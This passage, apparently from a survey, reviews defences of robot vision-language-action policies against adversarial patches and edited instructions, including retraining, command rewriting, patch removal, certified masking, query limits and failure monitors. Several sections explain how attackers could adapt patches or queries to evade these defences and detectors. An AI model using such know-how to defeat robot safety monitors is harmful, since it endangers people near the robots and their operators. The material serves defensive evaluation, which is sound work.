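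Forgetting is easy to miss if the developer measures only the repaired weakness. Srikanth and colleagues report no count for the original wording after retraining in their robot trials, and neither of the two PiPER studies reports how the hardened robot performed without a patch. The simulated tests of Q-DEG cover only Spatial, so they can't show whether the policy became worse at other tasks, such as opening drawers. A developer should rerun every task the policy is supposed to perform, including those not used in the search.

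RALLY replaces a program with a repaired version only if it does better in the new scene and no worse in any earlier scene. Applied literally to a VLA model, this rule would reject almost every update. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time in each of ten scenes, and the developer tests it in two rounds of ten runs per scene. The second round will look worse in at least one scene about 98% of the time, even though the policy is the same. It makes more sense to pool the results from the old scenes and set a limit in advance on the total drop in success rate.

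### Attacking the repaired policy

Holding back some of the failures, as Q-DIG and Q-DEG do, tests whether the policy has learned more than the exact examples it trained on. This doesn't show whether the policy is now harder to attack, because the held-back failures come from the same generator and have similar phrasing or the same few kinds of scene. OpenVLA-OFT gained 25 points on Q-DIG's sentences but less than one point on ERT's, which shows how narrow the learning can be.

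The failures used for retraining were found by attacking the old policy, so success on them does not show that the retrained policy is more robust. For example, two equally fragile policies might each fail in a different tenth of all scenes. If a search collects the scenes that defeat the first, the second will succeed in most of them, although it is no more robust. Retraining can likewise fix the failures in the collected scenes while introducing failures in others, which only a new search would find.

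Neither Srikanth and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues repeated their search on the retrained policy. Xu and colleagues don't describe building new patches against the finished encoder, though they updated the patch and the encoder in turn during training, much as Lin and colleagues alternated between attacker and robot in navigation. Zhang and colleagues built new patches against each hardened OpenVLA-OFT policy, running EDPA for the same 50,000 steps as against the original. The table shows success rates with patches on both cameras.

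| Suite and defence | No defence | Hardened, old patches | Hardened, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, direct hardening | 22.2% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Goal, transferred change | 22.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| Long, direct hardening | 10.0% | 85.2% | 43.8% |
| Long, transferred change | 10.0% | 79.4% | 46.6% |

Once the attacker could adapt, Goal kept most of its protection, but Long lost more than half of the 75 points that direct hardening had appeared to add. The attacker still used the same attack that the encoder had trained against, so a different one might do more damage.

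*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* also tested its fine-tuned model against new patches made to attack that model. Its method, SARF, trains the encoder so that action tokens attend to the same parts of a patched image as they do in the original model when the image is clean. Under the new AGSD patches, the fine-tuned OpenVLA failed 28.6% of rollouts, slightly more than the 23.5% it failed without a patch. On the PiPER arm, SARF raised success under a printed AGSD patch from 23.0% to 65.0%, while EDPA's defence raised it to 40.7%.

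These are the best results of any defence in this section, but the same team developed SARF and AGSD, and built SARF to block the mechanism that AGSD exploits. The team leaves attacks by third parties to future work. It is also worth checking that the new patches are as strong as they could be, since the original model failed every rollout under AGSD. If a patch built with full access still does almost nothing when it covers a fifth of the image, the search probably got stuck.

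Both second attacks used the repaired model's gradients. RALLY's adversary has no access to gradients and attacks the revised program in every round, but it can read the program's code. Yoo and colleagues report that success under unfamiliar scene changes rose by 14 to 20 percent, but they measured this on fixed benchmarks, not against a new adversary.

For a VLA model, a developer can run the missing black-box test with existing tools. The first step is to keep one generator out of training, for instance by retraining on Q-DIG's instructions and testing on ERT's. The second is to rerun the original search from scratch on the retrained policy, with the same budget, and compare how many valid failures it finds and how soon. For Q-DIG on the ten Goal tasks, the second step takes about 6,000 more simulated rollouts after each round of retraining.

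## Protecting a policy without retraining it

Many operators can't retrain the policy they use, because they lack the weights, the demonstrations or the computing time. They can still change the instruction before it reaches the policy, clean up the camera image, restrict queries, or stop the robot when something goes wrong. Some of these defences read the policy's internal activations, so they work only for operators who run the model on their own hardware.

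As with retraining, a defence can look effective just because the attacker prepared for the original policy. An adaptive test reruns the attack with the defence in place and assumes the attacker knows how the defence works. Most of the defences in this section seem to have no reported adaptive test.

### Rewriting commands

Since one word can decide whether a robot succeeds, an operator could translate each command into wording that the policy handles well. Watts and Cui built such a translator in three stages:

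1. They scored 5,453 phrasings from 228 tasks. For the eight tasks they could simulate, they ran each phrasing 36 times. For the others, they measured how far the predicted gripper movement was from recorded demonstrations.
2. A language model turned the scores into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping the word "plate" and never replacing it with "dish".
3. When a command arrives, a language model rewrites it once under these rules, using notes that another model has made about the scene. This takes about 12 seconds with Claude and about 4 with a small local model.

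On twelve tasks that were not used to derive the rules, rewriting instructions improved $\pi_0$'s success rate by a relative 16 to 27%. With convoluted phrasings, success rose from 24.5% to about 31%, closing a little over half of the gap to the 36.1% that $\pi_0$ achieved with the benchmark's own wording. The rules were necessary, because rephrasing without them left success at 24.3%.

On natural rephrasings of LIBERO commands, rewriting raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate from 93.6% to 97.8% for tasks from its fine-tuning data and made no difference for other tasks. Watts and Cui don't report whether rewriting also helps with the convoluted phrasings that halved $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate, which leave the most room for improvement.

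A language model wrote the convoluted phrasings they call adversarial, without searching for ones that make $\pi_0$ fail. An attacker who knows about the rewriter would look for commands that still cause failures after rewriting, and could try to mislead the rewriter as well as the policy. The rewriter would probably undo a misspelling that redirects the robot, since a language model can easily correct a stray letter in "stove". It can't repair an edit that names a different object, because nothing in the command shows what the user originally wanted.

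Rewriting can make a good command worse. Rephrasing the benchmark's own commands without the rules lowered the success rate from 36.1% to 30.5%, although that comparison covers only twelve commands. An operator could avoid this risk by not rewriting commands already known to work.

*VLA Grounder* (2026) trains its rewriter on the robot's successes instead of using written rules. The rewriter mainly replaces abstract, rare or ambiguous names with visible features such as colour and shape. After training in simulation with $\pi_0$, it helped a different policy on a real SO-101 arm reach the right target in 38 of 50 trials, compared with 26 without it. This is evidence that rewriting can work outside simulation, but the trials didn't measure resistance to an attacker.

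### Strengthening the effect of the instruction

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses policies that follow the scene and neglect the instruction. The first of the method's two parts is a form of retraining that averages the training loss over many phrasings of each instruction. On reworded Goal instructions, it raised $\pi_0$'s success rate from 45.1% to 66.8%.

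The second part acts while the robot runs. The policy makes one prediction with the instruction $\ell$ and another with no instruction, written $\varnothing$. The difference between them is the effect of the language, and the program enlarges it. If $s$ is the score that the policy gives to an action $a$ after observation $o$, the new score is

$$\tilde{s}(a) = s(a \mid o, \varnothing) + \gamma\,\bigl[s(a \mid o, \ell) - s(a \mid o, \varnothing)\bigr], \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

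With $\gamma = 1$, this is the ordinary prediction. Without the first part, this steering raised success on the reworded Goal instructions by 4.2 points for $\pi_0$ and 0.8 points for $\pi_{0.5}$. It also lowered $\pi_0$'s success on the original instructions by 3.5 points across the four suites.

Even these small gains may not come from steering. When the instruction is blank, the two predictions should be identical and the formula should change nothing, yet $\pi_0$'s success rose from 25.2% to 63.4%. For $\pi_{0.5}$, setting $\gamma$ to 1.05, which barely alters the prediction, produced almost the same average improvement on corrupted instructions as setting it to 1.5. The steered policies were probably fine-tuned differently from the ones they were compared with, since the paper plots separate training curves for them. The results don't show that steering protects a policy without changing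 its weights.

Steering also amplifies whatever the attacker has written. With 40% of the words masked, $\pi_0$'s success fell from 55.1% at $\gamma = 1.5$ to 25.8% at $\gamma = 3$, so Zhan and colleagues recommend moderate values of $\gamma$.

Their runs with blank instructions also suggest that protecting the instruction matters most in Goal. The unmodified $\pi_{0.5}$ completed only 11% of Goal rollouts in these runs, compared with 65% of Spatial, 52% of Object and 72% of Long. This supports the explanation that edited instructions do the most damage in Goal because the scene there doesn't reveal the task.

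### Compressing and blurring the image

An operator can process every camera image to try to destroy a patch's pattern. Han and colleagues state that DURA's patches remain effective under common transformations. They tested JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels per colour, and added Gaussian noise. Under the strongest compression, OpenVLA still failed 90% of LIBERO rollouts and $\pi_0$-FAST failed all of them. Failure rates were 98% to 100% under the other two transformations.

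These figures have two problems as a measure of black-box attacks. The patches in this test were probably made with gradients, since they caused failure rates of up to 100%, while DURA's black-box patches made OpenVLA fail 86.0% of rollouts with no defence. The paper also compares the results with failure rates on unprocessed images without a patch. Heavy compression or noise can make a policy fail even without a patch, as Gaussian noise may have done in the VLA-Fool tests. A run with the transformation and an ordinary picture in place of the patch would separate the effect of the transformation from that of the patch.

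The robot's actions are better evidence that the patches still worked. The share of steps that matched the attacker's target stayed close to its level without a defence, and fell most under the strongest compression and the coarsest colours. DURA's patches are mostly shapes and smooth areas of colour, which these transformations leave largely intact. The attacker had not prepared for the transformations, and one who did would presumably do at least as well.

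Han and colleagues did not test blurring, but *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) cites another study of patch attacks on VLA models in which Gaussian blur and JPEG compression gave only limited protection.

### Finding the patch and removing it

Processing only the patch preserves more of the scene. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, use OpenVLA's own attention to find suspicious regions. Every 20 control steps, their program does the following:

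1. It looks for regions that have held the model's attention for some time, and discounts attention that the known position of the arm can explain.
2. It tries nine edits on up to five regions, including blurring, painting them grey and filling them in from their surroundings.
3. It prefers an edit that draws attention away from the region and makes the next action more certain. A different kind of edit must have a similar effect on attention elsewhere in the image.
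4. It keeps the chosen edit for the following steps, unless the arm moves into the region or the predicted action becomes unusable.

The table shows OpenVLA's success rate over the four LIBERO suites.

| In view | No defence | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.8% | 67.5% |
| Plain grey patch | 67.9% | 59.2% |
| UADA | 0.0% | 52.9% |
| EDPA | 3.3% | 53.8% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0.0% | 54.6% |
| UPA | 8.8% | 38.3% |

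This is a large recovery from attacks that had stopped the robot almost completely. But the defence also lowered success by almost nine points when no attacker was present and a harmless grey square was in view. On NORA, another VLA model, the defence raised success under UADA only from 37.1% to 40.1%.

The reported average is 549 milliseconds per control step, about twice the normal time, but the full check every 20 steps takes 5.9 seconds. A real robot would have to stop for that long during each check or keep acting on an outdated image.

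Zhu and colleagues used patches prepared in advance. An attacker who knew the method could penalise attention to the patch while designing it, or place the patch near the arm, where the program is less likely to select a region for editing.

Horiba and colleagues modify the model's activations rather than the image. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's activations into individual features, and found one feature that becomes active when a UADA patch is visible. When a simple classifier detects the patch, the program subtracts part of that feature. The defense raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate on Long from 26.0% to 32.4% when the patch appeared ten times during a rollout.

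The classifier worked much better than the repair. It recognised the patch about 85% of the time, with false alarms in fewer than 1% of cases. Knowing exactly when the patch was present didn't improve the repair further, so the limitation is in subtracting the feature. An operator might gain more by using the classifier to pause the robot. But Horiba and colleagues built and tested everything with one type of patch, so the classifier's accuracy on other patches is unknown.

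### Masks with a guarantee

In *CertVLA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on what a patch can do. Their program uses a fixed set of masks, arranged so that any patch up to a chosen size is completely covered by at least one of them. The program doesn't have to identify which one.

The program covers the image with one mask $i$ and gets an action $A_i$ from the policy. It then adds each mask $j$ separately to get $A_{i,j}$. If every $A_{i,j}$ is close enough to $A_i$, the robot executes $A_i$. One of the second masks must have hidden the patch, so $A_i$ is close to an action that the policy would have chosen without seeing the patch. This holds whatever the attacker printed, so the guarantee covers an attacker who knows everything about the defence.

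The defense assumes that the patch fits the size limit in every defended camera view. Even then, the actions can agree with one another and still fail at the task. If no mask passes the check, the program executes the best unverified action. An operator could stop the robot instead, but an attacker could then halt it by making the check fail.

Under patch attacks in simulation, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 94% of rollouts, and every successful rollout passed every check. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 90.8% of rollouts, but only 76.5% of rollouts both succeeded and passed every check. The OpenVLA model in the same comparison had extra training on masked images, so its result isn't evidence for a defence without retraining. On a real Piper arm, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch, four with a patch, and six with the patch and the defence. Only three of those six passed every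 check, and the difference between four and six successes could easily be due to chance.

The checks also require many predictions. With 64 masks, one of the settings tested, even the fastest successful check needs 66 predictions. OpenVLA took 265 milliseconds per prediction in Zhu and colleagues' tests, so running all 66 one after another would take about 17 seconds for each decision.

### Limiting and screening queries

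Query attacks need repeated access to the policy, so an operator who offers it as an online service can slow them by limiting the number of queries. At 1,000 queries a day, DURA's default budget of 204,800 would take 205 days. A quarter of that budget, which Han and colleagues found still fairly effective, would take 51 days. If the attacker has to send each candidate in 16 separate frames, these times rise to about nine years and just over two years.

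A limit of 1,000 queries a day would delay the attack for months, but it would also stop a working robot within minutes. At 265 milliseconds per control step, OpenVLA makes 1,000 queries in less than four and a half minutes, and 204,800 in about 15 hours. A policy that predicts a whole chunk of actions at a time makes fewer queries, but at one per second it would still reach the limit in 17 minutes. An attacker could also divide the queries among several accounts.

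Looking for suspicious patterns in queries is more promising than counting them. DURA sends the same recorded frames repeatedly, changing only the patch. Consecutive images from a real robot are also nearly identical, so similarity alone is not enough to identify the attack. A better sign is that the scene doesn't change in response to the policy's commands. After a command to move left, the next real image should show the arm further left, whereas an attacker's recorded frame shows it in the same place.

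An attacker could try to imitate a real robot by running a simulation and sending its images in a plausible order. That would slow the search and make it harder to compare many patches on the same frame. Han and colleagues did not test query limits or detectors, so it is unclear how much protection either would provide.

Neither measure affects a transfer attack, which needs no queries to the victim. They also do little against an attacker who has found a damaging instruction using a public model and needs to submit it only once.

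### Monitoring the robot's behaviour

If an attack gets through, the operator can still limit the harm by stopping the robot. *SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector that uses the features in the policy's last layer. A small network, trained on successful and failed rollouts from several tasks, turns these features into a score that rises as failure becomes more likely. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which the developers set from successful rollouts to control how often false alarms occur. The guarantee on false alarms assumes that new rollouts resemble those used to set the threshold, and it doesn't cover how many failures the detector will catch.

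On tasks left out of training, the detector scored a failed rollout higher than a successful one about 78% of the time, averaged over four simulated settings, compared with 50% by chance. It adds less than a millisecond per prediction. On a real Franka arm, it raised an alarm in one trial after the policy froze and in another after an object slipped from the gripper.

The detector was trained on ordinary failures, such as missed grasps. An attack may produce similar features once the robot begins to struggle. But a patch can also alter the features the detector uses, so an attacker might find one that causes failure while keeping the detector's score low.

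Limits on force, speed and workspace don't have this weakness if a separate controller enforces them using its own sensors. They restrict how the robot moves, whatever the policy predicts. But many harmful actions are physically gentle. An arm can freeze or carefully pick up a knife without exceeding a force limit.

The table gives a judgement of which attack goals each safeguard could catch. One of the safeguards is a simple timer that stops the robot if the task takes too long.

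| Attack goal | Failure detector | Force, speed and workspace limits | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task failure | often | only if a limit is exceeded | yes, but late |
| Needlessly long execution | possibly | no | yes |
| Constraint violations | unlikely if the task succeeds | yes, for the quantities measured | no |
| Frozen arm | yes, in at least one real trial | no | yes |
| A different task | uncertain | not within normal limits | not if completed in time |

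An attack that makes the robot do a different task is the hardest to catch because the robot may perform that task competently. The operator would need an independent check of the result against the user's original request. Attacks that make the robot complete the right task unsafely are also hard to catch. *SAFE* labels rollouts only by whether the task was completed, so a rollout in which the robot knocks over a wine bottle but finishes the task counts as a good example in training.

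The limits also need realistic thresholds, because a controller that stopped at every violation counted in the SABER tests would make even an unattacked robot useless.

A program can correct actions instead of stopping the robot. *ActionGround* (Chandra, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) checks a policy's actions against the expected phases of the task and the physics of the arm. In simulation, with a constant error added to the actions, its correction raised the success rate from 35% to 95%. The correction should also help against an attack that produces jerky or physically implausible movements, but it may do nothing about a smooth movement towards the wrong object.

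### Attacking the defended policy

The table shows how far the tests of each defence have gone.

| Defence | Tested with | Attack rerun against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction rewriting | natural and convoluted phrasings | no |
| Language steering | reworded and corrupted instructions | no |
| Compression, fewer colours, noise | existing DURA patches | no, but the patches already worked |
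| RECLAIM | four existing patch attacks | no |
| Suppressing a patch feature | one patch attack | no |
| CertVLA | existing patches and textures | a proof covers all patches within the size limit |
| Query limits and detectors | no robot test found | no |
| *SAFE* | ordinary failures | no |
| ActionGround | added noise and constant errors | no |

Black-box attacks are well suited to filling these gaps. RECLAIM chooses among separate edits, so an attacker has no smooth gradient to follow. A gradient-based attack might fail for that reason alone, making the defence look stronger than it is. DURA needs only the final actions, so a tester can treat the policy and its defence as one system and search for patches that work against both.

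To evaluate instruction rewriting, the tester can run Q-DIG and pass every new command through the rewriter before it reaches the robot. Rewriting takes 12 seconds per command, so it adds two hours to a full search of 600 commands on Goal, which is little compared with the time the rollouts take. The tester should check the meaning of both the attacker's command and the rewritten one, because the rewriter may have changed the task.

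Repeating DURA against RECLAIM would be slower. If every candidate requires a full 5.9-second check, the default budget would take about two weeks on one graphics card, even with a single frame per candidate, and a quarter of the budget would take three and a half days. The tester would then have to run the best patches in full rollouts, because RECLAIM keeps earlier edits in memory, which single frames don't test.

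When a failure detector protects the robot, an attack should count as successful only if the robot fails before the alarm sounds, or if the alarm comes too late to prevent harm. The tester also needs to record how often the defended robot stops when not under attack. Otherwise, a detector that stops every rollout would appear perfect.
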